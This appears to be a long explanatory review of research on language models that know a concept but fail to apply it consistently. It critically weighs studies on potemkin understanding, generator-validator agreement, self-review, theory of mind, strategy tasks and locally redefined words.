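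Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fit the suspicion that labels are part of the problem. It made no errors when generating examples of biases or editing posts, but it disagreed with the label on 31% of the questions that asked it to classify biases. A model with no grasp of the biases should have struggled with all three tasks. However, recognising a bias in a rambling post may also be harder than inventing a clear example. Without figures for how often the psychologists agreed with each other, we can't distinguish between these explanations.

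Problems with labels are less likely in game theory, where automatic graders checked the mathematics, but still possible. One task asked the models to turn a story about a couple deciding how to dress for a date into a symmetric game. Gemini 2.0 Flash described payoffs that are the same for both people in every case, which makes the game symmetric, but the grader marked its answer wrong. There may have been an error in another part of the answer, or the grader may have misread it.

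The results also depend on how strictly the researchers graded the definitions. A lenient grader accepts vague definitions, and any later mistake by the same model then counts as a potemkin instead of as a sign that it never had the concept. Stricter grading would lower the 94.2% and might also lower the potemkin rates.

Doubling the classification errors is justified as an ordinary correction for chance, and Mancoridis and colleagues explain it each time they use it. But as with the business hypotheses, the correction can mislead if one answer is right more often than the other. Literary techniques and game theory avoid this problem because each concept had five true and five false examples, but the Reddit labels were not deliberately balanced. Readers may also compare the scaled and unscaled rates as if they measured the same thing, because they are printed side by side under one heading.

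### The models are old

The study tested no models newer than early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on models from 2026, so the potemkin rates should not be quoted as figures for current chatbots. The tax cases described earlier give some reason to expect that the problem persists, since models in that 2026 study often detected a conflict in one task and ignored it in another.

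The study gives no clear sign that more reasoning solves the problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from the same base as DeepSeek-V3, made fewer classification errors than V3 (23.5% against 28.5%) and contradicted itself less. But it did no better at generation and much worse at editing, where it failed 52% of the time against V3's 36%. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the largest models, though better equipped to form general procedures, won't necessarily form them or rely on them when they should. It recommends testing whether a model can integrate its understanding across capacities. Asking a model both to define and to apply a concept is a simple test of that kind.

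Some of the tasks would be fairly easy to rerun. The data is public, so anyone can give a new model the classification questions and compare its answers with the labels. Automatic graders can handle the game theory tasks, but generation and editing in the other two subjects would need human graders again. The published questions and answers may also have entered the training data of newer models, so a convincing replication would need new examples of the same concepts, and people to attempt them too.

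## Does a model judge its own output by the concept it used to write it?

Generator–evaluator agreement is how often a model, in a separate query, classifies its own text as having the property the instructions required. The 2025 incoherence test measured this agreement for examples and non-examples of concepts, but the idea is older.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) introduces this inconsistency with an example from September 2023. ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

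Agreement between a model's output and its judgment of that output can also hide errors. In the terms of *The Future of Facts* (2026), a model that names London as the capital of France fails at generation. If it then accepts that answer, it also fails at verification, even though its output and judgment agree.

### Guarding against automatic approval

A model that approved everything would score 100% if "true" always counted as agreement, so Li and colleagues varied the matching answer. In three of their six tasks, the model sometimes had to write a bad answer on purpose, which made "false" the matching verdict. In the other three, it had to choose between two texts shown in random order. A model that always answered "true", or always chose the first text, would agree with itself only half the time.

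| Task | What the model writes | What it then judges | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A right and a wrong answer to a sum | Whether an answer is right | 75.6% | 67.7% | 53.9% |
| Planning | A change to one number that makes an equation reach a target, or miss it | Whether the new equation is right | 62.0% | 66.0% | 50.2% |
| Conflicting instructions | A text in the voice of someone who would oppose the assignment | Which of two people wrote it | 52.0% | 79.6% | 49.0% |
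| Trivia | A right and a misleading answer | Which one is right | 95.3% | 89.6% | 79.9% |
| Style | A rewrite that is, say, funnier | Which version is funnier | 94.3% | 92.6% | 74.6% |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or a harmful reply | Whether the reply is harmful | – | – | 51.6% |
| Average | | | 75.8% | 79.1% | 59.9% |

The GPT models have no score for harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply whatever the instructions were. After correction for chance, GPT-4 averages about 0.52 and Alpaca, an open model, averages about 0.20.

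Disagreement can come from a fault in the writing rather than the judging. In one of the conflicting assignments, the model had to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment (the right to bear arms in the US Constitution) as an advocate of gun control. If it just praised the amendment and later attributed the text to a supporter, that judgment was sensible, because the text had failed to express the assigned point of view.

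### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also used agreement between writing and judging to improve a model without an answer key. They had Alpaca 30B write and judge answers, then trained it only on the cases where the two steps agreed. They repeated the process with the newly trained model.

Agreement rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three. (The starting figure is higher than the 59.9% in the table because the model now reasoned step by step on the arithmetic and planning tasks.) Training without discarding any examples left agreement at 63.4%.

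The first round also raised the model's average writing score over the six tasks from 64% to 76%, and its average judging accuracy from 80% to 87%. This is probably because answers on which the writing and judging steps agree are more often right. On trivia, their match with the answer key was 10% higher than that of the other answers.

Later rounds increased agreement without improving the writing. Between the first round and the third, the average writing score fell from 76% to 74%. On the planning task, agreement rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, while the share of correct answers fell from 63.1% to 47.5%, nearly its starting level. Li and colleagues describe performance in the later rounds as steady, which is true of the judging but not of this task. Correct answers may have fallen because the judging question covered only whether the equation was correct, while the assignment also required the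 model to change exactly one number.

With the smaller Alpaca 7B, agreement on the style task rose from 61% to 82%, but the rewrites became slightly worse. Training for agreement therefore works best when most of the model's consistent answers are already right.

### Comparing rankings of every candidate answer

Li and colleagues tested models only on answers the models had written. But people also use models to judge answers from other sources, including answers the same model would rarely give. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared how strongly a model favors each of many candidate answers when writing and when judging.

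Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". Conversely, "fruit" was its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

Rodriguez and colleagues gave each candidate answer two scores. The writing score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model starts its answer with the candidate's first word or word fragment. The judging score is log(P(yes) / P(no)), where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model replies "yes" or "no" when asked whether the candidate is right. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

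For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.76 on questions about categories, like those about poodles and olives. Much of this arose because both scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The correlation was 0.55 among the right answers alone and 0.45 among the wrong ones. On trivia questions, where the data contained only right answers, it was 0.19.

RankAlign is a training method that makes the two scores agree more closely. Given two candidates, it trains the model to assign a higher probability of "yes" to the one it is more likely to write. This raised the correlation by an average of about 0.32 across models and tasks. On the category questions, Gemma's correlation rose to 0.94 with little loss of accuracy.

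Training can make a model more consistent with itself but less accurate. For Gemma on trivia, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%. The share of correct answers whose first word was among its 100 most likely openings also fell, from 88.6% to 44.5%. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the overall loss of accuracy as mild, and for the two Llama models they tested, writing accuracy on trivia hardly changed.

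Part of the mismatch that RankAlign tries to remove isn't really inconsistency. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct answers to the same question. A good model should accept both when judging answers, but it will write "heart attack" far more often because that phrase is more common.

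Their solution is to ask the model for a wrong answer as well. Let V be the probability that the model assigns to an answer being right. Let u be its average chance of choosing that answer when it considers the answer right, and w its average chance of choosing it as a wrong answer when it considers the answer wrong. For an ideally consistent model,

P(writes it when asked for a right answer) = V × u,

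P(writes it when asked for a wrong answer) = (1 − V) × w.

Dividing the first line by the second and rearranging gives

V / (1 − V) = [P(writes it when asked for a right answer) / P(writes it when asked for a wrong answer)] × (w / u).

If a phrase is equally common in both situations, w / u is 1 and the phrase's frequency cancels out. The researchers can't measure w or u, so they have to assume the phrase is equally common in both.

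This correction required no further training and raised the correlation between writing and judging from 0.32 to 0.48 on naming members of a category, from 0.16 to 0.25 on following instructions, and from 0.34 to 0.39 on programming. A simpler correction, subtracting the text's likelihood without a question, did better on instructions (0.44) but worse than no correction on programming (0.22). A bias toward common wording therefore accounts for some of the gap between writing and judging, but a considerable gap remains.

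### Twelve tests on newer models

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, returned to yes/no judgments, with newer models and many more concepts. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work, and had each model name the concept behind each question. This produced 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances. Each instance combined one model, one question and one of twelve tests.

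The tests fall into three families:

- In the question-editing tests, the model changes a multiple-choice question and then solves it. For example, the answers to "What is 3 + 5?" might be 8, 9, 10 and 11. The model could change the question to "What is 3 + 15?" and add the option "None of the above", which it should then choose.
- In the rationale tests, the model writes an answer with a particular kind of explanation. In one case, GPT-5.1 had to give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation. It recommended admitting a patient with lung disease and fever to hospital, and later agreed that its explanation was incomplete.
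- In the remaining tests, which Mancoridis and Hitzig call ontological, the model writes examples of a concept or lists attributes. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. It then denied that the line had all the listed attributes.

Ten of the twelve tests end with a yes/no question, and "yes" always counts as agreement. The table gives the results for all models together.

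| What the model had to write | What "yes" means | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right explanation | Sound | 83% | 0.66 |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | Flawed | 79% | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong explanation | Flawed | 90% | 0.79 |
| Right answer, incomplete explanation | Flawed | 46% | −0.08 |
| Valid example of a concept | Sound | 94% | 0.89 |
| Invalid example | Flawed | 83% | 0.67 |
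| Example with attributes that all fit | Sound | 89% | 0.78 |
| Example with an attribute that doesn't fit | Flawed | 96% | 0.91 |
| List of valid examples | Sound | 80% | 0.60 |
| List of a concept's properties | Sound | 89% | 0.77 |

Individual models differed much more than these averages suggest. On the task of pairing a right answer with a wrong explanation, GPT-4o's judgements matched what it had written every time, while GPT-5 scored −0.05, about the same as guessing. Mistral Large classified only 28% of its invalid examples as invalid, but accepted all its lists of properties. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. However, each model had only about 33 instances per test, so small differences between models mean little.

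The verdicts were fairly stable. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 instances five times each, and 92.3% of the results matched the most common result for that instance, compared with about 69% expected from coin tosses.

The tests measure agreement only among cases that pass certain checks. For multiple-choice benchmarks, Mancoridis and Hitzig left out questions the model had originally answered wrongly. They also left out cases where a model refused to write a deliberately bad explanation, as GPT-5.2 did for a question about exercise. Since models fail these checks on different questions, their scores don't cover exactly the same questions.

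Mistakes in the prompts may also have caused some of the disagreement. One prompt's example of an incomplete explanation is that 11 is the prime number among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. But this explanation is complete. It rules out the other options and is enough to prove that 11 is prime. Another prompt, for generating examples of a concept, lists rose, sunflower and daisy as examples of "tulip". A model that followed these illustrations would write something that didn't meet the stated requirement, and would be correct if it later judged that output a failure.

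### Do models that agree with themselves make fewer mistakes?

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested models against a collection of medical mistakes and found that those that agreed with themselves more often made more of the mistakes. This counts against using self-agreement to choose between models that do equally well on ordinary benchmarks.

The mistakes come from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* by Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025). They had one model play a patient and another play a doctor, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find mistakes in the conversations. In one conversation, the model doctor played down the risk of stomach bleeding from taking certain antidepressants with ibuprofen. Gemini 2.5 Flash then turned each mistake into a short patient message that might provoke the same mistake in other models.

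Medical experts reviewed 299 of these mistakes and confirmed 211 distinct ones, but another model graded the answers that the models gave to the new messages. The plain-language summary of *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* refers to "real-world medical errors", which could give the impression that the errors happened to real patients.

Mancoridis and Hitzig sorted the mistakes by 49 medical concepts, such as triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) and bleeding risk. For each model and concept, they used three numbers:

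- Y is the share of the confirmed mistakes that the model reproduced.
- A is its accuracy on related questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.
- C is its average chance-corrected agreement over the twelve tests.

They then estimated how the expected value of Y depends on the other two:

log(Y / (1 − Y)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of reproducing a mistake. The estimate for β₂ was 1.116, so an increase of 0.2 in agreement multiplies those odds by e^(0.2 × 1.116), or about 1.25. A model that reproduces 70% of the mistakes would then reproduce about 74%. Higher exam accuracy went with fewer mistakes.

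### How strong is the evidence?

The 440 rows in the analysis are not independent, because results for the same concept tend to resemble each other, and so do results from the same model. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none exists. It was below 0.000001 when Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for the resemblance within concepts, and it rose to 0.036 when they also allowed for the resemblance within models.

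Even that figure is probably too favorable. Mancoridis and Hitzig say they left Gemini 3 Pro out of the clinical analysis, and 440 rows fit nine models and 49 concepts, though another passage mentions ten models. With so few models, the usual formula tends to overstate how certain a result is. A common precaution, using a t-distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are models, raises the p-value to about 0.07.

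The link also disappears within individual models. When the analysis compares only concepts tested on the same model, β₂ falls to 0.147 (p = 0.66). Knowing that GPT-5 agrees with itself more about epilepsy than about asthma wouldn't help predict which of the two it makes more mistakes on. Mancoridis and Hitzig therefore treat agreement as a characteristic of the whole model.

But the study had little chance of detecting a link within a model, because its agreement scores for single concepts are noisy. For each model and concept, C averages at most twelve test results, many of which seem to rest on a single yes/no answer. If the twelve tests were unrelated, C would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, based on the published spread of each test. The actual standard deviation was 0.21. By this rough calculation, the average correlation between two tests is only about 0.02, so the tests barely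 measure a common trait for single concepts.

Comparing whole models is less noisy, but there are few models to compare. The table shows agreement on one of the twelve tests, the right answer with a wrong explanation, alongside the mistakes that Proniakin and colleagues recorded.

| Model | Agreement on this test | Medical mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 85% |
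| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 47% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 fit the pattern well, but GPT-5.2 was more self-consistent than most models and made the fewest mistakes. One or two more models like GPT-5.2 could weaken the pattern considerably.

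Proniakin and colleagues kept a mistake only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced it, and they suggest that this may explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor result. Because that model also has high agreement on several tests, the selection may have made the link look stronger.

Differences in general ability could also contribute. GPT-4o is much older than GPT-5.2 and gives worse medical advice, whatever its agreement score. Controlling for exam accuracy should help, but the average was already 90%, so exam accuracy is a weak guide to which models will warn a patient about chest pain.

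### The test that matters most

Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different test each time. Without the incomplete-explanation test, β₂ fell from 1.116 to 0.617 and the p-value rose to 0.24. Leaving out any other test changed the estimate much less, although in three cases the p-value rose slightly above 0.05.

They connect this test to a common medical mistake, in which a model gives broadly correct advice but leaves out something essential. In one case, a patient with heart disease mentioned chest tightness and asked whether it was just anxiety. The model listed warning signs that would require emergency care, but its confirmed mistake was not putting urgent safety instructions first.

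A model that approves its own incomplete explanation gets a low agreement score on this test. If this were the same weakness that causes omissions in medical advice, models with low scores should make more mistakes, but in the data they tend to make fewer.

A model's thoroughness might explain this better. A model may tend to give full explanations even when the instructions call for an incomplete one. If it then judges that nothing is missing, it is right, but the test counts a disagreement. The same habit would lead to fewer omissions in medical advice. This may have happened when GPT-5 was asked to write an incomplete explanation of a 13-year-old's knee pain. It linked the diagnosis to her age, her sports injury and the location of the pain, then judged that the explanation was not incomplete. Many readers would probably agree. The study didn't check independently whether the explanations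 were incomplete, so it can't confirm or rule out this account.

### Could it be a habit of saying yes?

Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate self-consistency from a tendency to answer yes. This is a serious weakness, because "yes" is the agreeing answer in all ten yes/no tests. A model that always said yes on those ten and guessed on the other two would get a perfect score on the ten and 0.83 overall, well above the average of 0.66 in the clinical analysis. Correcting for chance at 50% doesn't solve this, as it didn't for the business hypotheses. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by varying which answer counted as agreement.

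Leniency towards their own writing can't explain the models' high scores. "Yes" means that the text is sound in five of the ten tests and flawed in the other five. A model that always approved its own work would agree with itself on the first five and disagree on the rest, for an average chance-corrected score of zero. On average, the models accepted 87% of the texts that were supposed to be sound and only 21% of those that were supposed to be flawed.

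They didn't say yes to everything either, as the 46% on incomplete explanations shows. But a weaker tendency to say yes could still separate one model from another, and it would have the most influence when the right answer is unclear. That could be another reason the clinical result depends so heavily on this test. It could also affect medical advice directly, if a model that readily says yes also goes along with a patient who thinks his symptoms are only anxiety.

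This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A direct test would be to ask the same model both whether each text is a valid example and whether it is an invalid one. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, though the 2026 tests could count either answer as agreement.

### Systems that review their own work

Many systems now have a model check its own output without human review. A coding agent may review the change it has just made to a program, and a medical assistant may check whether its advice includes the necessary warnings. Mancoridis and Hitzig argue that such a check is meaningful only if the model uses a concept the same way when it writes the output and when it checks it.

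How often a model agrees with its own answers when it reviews them can't show whether the review catches mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A strict reviewer rejects 80 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones. It agrees with the writer 87.5% of the time, and 2.3% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A lenient reviewer rejects only 10 wrong answers and 9 right ones. It agrees with the writer 98.1% of the time, but 9.2% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with 10% without any review.

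Someone choosing between these reviewers by how often they agree with the writer would pick the worse one, because a useful reviewer must disagree whenever the writer is wrong. This holds regardless of the disputed clinical result.

Self-review can still help, because models are sometimes better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. *UQ* (2025) tested models on hard questions and found that their ability to check answers improved faster than their ability to give them, though the trend was noisier with more models included. The best model at answering was not necessarily the best at checking. OpenAI's o3, for example, checked answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer can therefore choose a different model to review the output, but its errors may not be independent, since earlier studies cited by Mancoridis and Hitzig found that leading models often make the same mistakes.

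Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest using agreement scores before deployment to identify models that need human oversight or an outside check. A low score is a good reason to investigate, but a high score is much harder to interpret unless someone else has graded a sample of the answers. With those grades, a developer can measure how many wrong answers the reviewer catches and how many right ones it rejects.

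## In which other tasks do models know a concept but fail to apply it?

The potemkin benchmark compared how models define concepts with how they use them in literature, psychology and game theory. Later studies have looked for similar gaps when models predict people's behavior, plan a business strategy, read contracts or improve definitions. An error can be concept misuse only if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the concept and the prompt contains the information it needs. Even then, the model may fail because the task is hard for other reasons, such as the calculations it requires. Many of the errors found in these later studies are therefore not concept misuse.

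### Predicting what a mistaken person will do

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people believe and to use this to understand their behavior. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested it with two-sentence stories. In one, Mary takes a can of Pringles to a supermarket checkout, and the chips inside are moldy. Each story comes with three questions:

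- Is Mary likely to know about the mold? (No, because she can't see into the can.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (She will pay.)
- If she paid, was that reasonable? (Yes.)

A model that correctly answers that Mary doesn't know about the mold must still use that fact to predict or judge her behavior. Gu and colleagues used language models to draft 3,600 stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators judged valid in every respect.

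*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports results on this test for three fairly small open models. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%. The gap is the accuracy on questions about what the person knows minus the average accuracy on questions about predicting and judging behavior.

| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable | Gap (points) |
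|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% | 71.9 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100% | 69.6% | 3.1% | 63.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% | 21.0 |

Llama's overall accuracy was 51.5%, close to what guessing would give, but its errors were systematic. It recognized that the person didn't know something in 99.4% of the stories, yet correctly predicted the person's behavior in only 28.9%. In at least 70.5% of the stories (99.4 − 28.9), it therefore recognized that the person didn't know something and still chose the action of someone who did. Guessing would have predicted behavior correctly half the time. Llama did much worse because it tended to answer as though the person knew what the reader knows.

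This is a clear case of concept misuse. The stories contain everything the model needs, and nobody has to calculate anything.

The questions about whether behavior was reasonable are weaker evidence. The main character is unaware in every story, so the correct answer is always "no" for what she knows and "reasonable" for what she did. A model biased towards negative answers would score very high on the first question and very low on the second, whatever it understood. GPT-oss-20B's scores of 100% and 3.1% are consistent with such a bias. It scored 69.6% on predicting behavior, where it had to choose between two actions. Adding stories in which Mary can see the mold would help distinguish a negative bias from a failure to use her beliefs.

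Saxena and colleagues also tried reminding each model of its own answer about what the person knew before asking what she would do. This raised Llama's accuracy at predicting behavior from 28.9% to 63.2%. Since the reminder only repeated the model's own answer, many of the original errors came from failing to use an answer it could already produce. Llama's accuracy at judging whether the behavior was reasonable rose much less, from 26.2% to 34.0%.

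Adding a similar behavior question with its correct answer to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy on behavior to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on reasonableness to 14.0%. Averaging the two scores would show only an improvement.

On two other theory-of-mind benchmarks, the gap was much smaller or reversed, ranging from −7.3 to 13.7 points. The models did badly on both kinds of question, so the small gap is a sign of general difficulty rather than of an ability to apply what they know. In one of these benchmarks, DynToM, models answer questions about how characters' beliefs and feelings change over five scenes. They identified a character's state of mind in a single scene only 17% to 31% of the time, with seven or eight options to choose from. When Saxena and colleagues supplied a table of the correct mental states, GPT-oss-20B still got only 14.5% of all questions right, about what guessing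 would achieve.

### Describing a strategy and carrying it out

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on an economic model that Harold Hotelling proposed in 1929. In one version, two cafés choose their locations and prices, and each tourist goes to the café with the lower total of price and walking cost. If walking cost rises with the square of the distance, the cafés do best far apart, because being close together forces them to compete harder on price. People might instead expect both cafés to move to the center, where they are close to the most customers.

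Three of Singh's eight questions asked the models to use market data to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs or the reason for a change in sales. GPT-4.1-mini, an ordinary model, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, each gave 27 answers under each of five kinds of prompt. GPT-5.2 judged separately whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly.

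| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini: right principle | GPT-4.1-mini: carried out | GPT-5-mini: right principle | GPT-5-mini: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 8 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Choose a framework and commit to it | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Look for contradictions in the reasoning | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| State principles, then predict, then decide | 9 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Argue against the conclusion | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

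When given only the question, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 29.6% of its answers but applied it in none. GPT-5-mini identified it in 37.0% and applied it in 18.5%. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to state its principles before applying them, both figures were 25.9%, and Singh concludes that this prompt completely closed the gap between identifying a principle and applying it.

That conclusion is too strong. The two figures became equal partly because GPT-5-mini identified the right principle less often, in 7 answers instead of 10, while the number of answers with a correct result rose only from 5 to 7. The judge also recorded a gap in 4 of the 27 answers. If a gap means that the principle was right but the execution was wrong, then 4 of the 7 correct principles still led to a wrong result, and 4 other answers reached a correct result without the right principle.

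It is also hard to tell how much of the gap is concept misuse. An economics student might understand why the cafés should be far apart but be unable to work out a rival's costs from a few prices. GPT-4.1-mini's zero probably also reflects a strict standard. On a separate 0-to-10 scale for conclusions and reasoning, its answers to these three questions averaged 5.76, so many were partly right.

One of the other five questions gives a better example of misuse. The models had to decide from market shares whether walking costs rose in proportion to distance or to its square. According to Singh, GPT-5-mini ran the correct diagnostic but then chose the wrong classification. It averaged 4.22, compared with 8.61 for GPT-4.1-mini, although it did better than the older model on most of the questions.

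### When a document gives a word a special meaning

A model can understand a word and still give a wrong answer because a document uses the word in an unusual way. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives an example from a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in Exhibit A and requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. The agreement doesn't require the distributor to report a confusingly similar name that isn't in Exhibit A. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong without the definition but answered correctly when given it.

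The model lacked the information it needed, so its wrong answer is not concept misuse. Wu and Xiao say that the reporting clause alone gives no sign of the narrow meaning. A lawyer might take the capital T as a hint to look for a definition, but the test offered only four answers and no way to ask for more of the contract.

Chatbots that answer questions about long documents often have the same problem, because a search program gives them only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with contracts, the search returned the relevant definition 29% to 44% of the time.

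Wu and Xiao tested whether models can use a new definition by giving them 1,244 questions whose prompts stated a new meaning for a word. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. DeepSeek's errors here are closer to concept misuse, since the definition was in the prompt.

The researchers then withheld the definitions. They invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group so that they could decide in advance which words would have a special meaning. The table shows how often two models answered wrongly without a definition.

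| Kind of word | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Models made more errors on redefined common words than on invented words, even though the invented words were new to them. This fits the idea that models default to a word's familiar meaning when it has one. An invented word has no familiar meaning, so they have to rely on the context.

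Many of these mistakes recur when the model is asked again. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong. When Wu and Xiao sampled ten more answers to each question, the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times in 93 of the 229 cases (41%). Taking the most common of the ten answers still gave a wrong result in 142 cases. For redefined common words, disagreement between samples was barely better than chance at identifying errors (AUROC 0.56), and the model's stated confidence was no better than chance (0.46).

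In 61 of the 229 cases, all ten repeated samples were correct although the original answer was wrong. This is odd because the original was supposed to be the model's most likely answer, so ten random samples should almost never agree on a different one. Something besides random sampling may have differed between the two runs, which would make the 41% less certain.

A second model would not have helped much. DeepSeek also got 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. Wu and Xiao would have expected 29% if the two models' errors were independent. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between two models' repeated errors on ordinary factual questions. When a word is redefined, both models are likely to know its usual meaning and make the same mistake.

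### Which definition helps?

Adding the source's definition of the word to the prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%. It corrected 209 wrong answers and made 6 correct answers wrong. Adding the model's own explanation of the word, written without seeing the source, raised accuracy only to 71%, because it corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong.

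The right answer sometimes shared words with the definition, which could have made the questions too easy. Wu and Xiao therefore looked at 180 questions where matching words did not single out any option. The source definition raised accuracy on these from 62% to 91%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%.

Errors on contract questions were harder to fix. GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 of 1,500 questions wrong without a definition, and still got 157 of those wrong with one. The definition also turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some of the 157 remaining errors could be concept misuse, because the model now had the definition. Another model attributed 53 of them to GPT-5.6 Terra using a term's usual meaning instead of the defined one, and others to faulty questions or information that was still missing. Wu and Xiao did not establish whether these labels were right.

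On a separate set of 671 contract questions built around the definitions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%. How much a definition helps evidently depends on the question.

Language models drafted the answer keys, which is a serious weakness. Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 questions from each of their four sources. Both models agreed with the key on 18 of the questions with invented vocabulary and 13 of those about contracts, but only 5 about a cryptocurrency exchange and 3 about Reddit communities. For many of the others, the checkers couldn't find a single answer that the source supported, though this doesn't prove that the key was wrong.

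One of the researchers also reviewed 27 of these questions, most of them chosen because the checks had revealed a disagreement. Fourteen were faulty or lacked enough evidence for an answer, including one whose options were just the letters A, B, C and D, with no text. Removing those 14 barely changed the main results, but most of the answer keys remain unchecked. The questions with invented vocabulary are therefore much better evidence than those about Reddit or the exchange, which Wu and Xiao treat as exploratory.

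### Finding counterexamples and repairing definitions

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong. If someone defines a game as an activity done for fun, a counterexample is a stressed professional who doesn't enjoy playing poker. Poker is still a game, so the definition needs revision.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models repeatedly test and revise definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, expert, lying and forgiving. One copy of a model tried to find a counterexample to the definition, then another revised the definition. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.5 did both for ten rounds. In others, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds.

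In the 50-round runs, the definitions' accuracy, as judged by Opus 4.5, rose slightly over the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. Their average length grew from 11 words to 95, often because the models added lists of special cases. The share of counterexamples that the judge accepted as valid fell from 48% to 9%. Showing the models the earlier counterexamples and repairs did not help.

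The models also kept reversing their own revisions. In Opus 4.5's definitions of an expert, the requirement to understand the principles of a subject appeared and disappeared about four times per run. This suggests that the revisions weren't converging on an answer, though it isn't self-contradiction.

The counterexamples were likely to get somewhat worse, because the prompt required one in every round, even when the definition had become hard to attack. An invalid counterexample can then cause an unnecessary repair. In one case, the definition of a neighbor required "close proximity", and the model objected that a rural family's nearest neighbor might live two miles away. The human raters and Opus 4.5 rejected this counterexample because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

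Opus 4.5 judged its own counterexamples more leniently than people did. Two researchers and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 of them and found 32% valid on average, while Opus accepted 60% of the same ones. Opus was more lenient in 96 of the 108 cases where it disagreed with a person. For example, Opus accepted make-believe without fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of "game", but four of the five people said it wasn't a game.

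The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Different pairs of raters agreed on between 57% and 78% of the counterexamples. This was better than chance, but philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether a case refutes a definition.

Opus 4.5's judgments of its own work bear more directly on misuse. Over the full ten-round runs, it accepted only 36% of the counterexamples it had written. In the tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig, models accepted 94% of the ordinary examples they wrote for a concept. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differed, but Opus often failed to write counterexamples that it would itself accept. The task is hard, so these failures don't show that Opus misunderstood what a counterexample is. Drucker and Mahowald didn't give people the same task, so nobody knows whether philosophers would do better over ten quick rounds.

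### Which errors are misuse, and do newer models make fewer?

The four sets of results call for different explanations, even though each involves a model that seems to know more than it uses.

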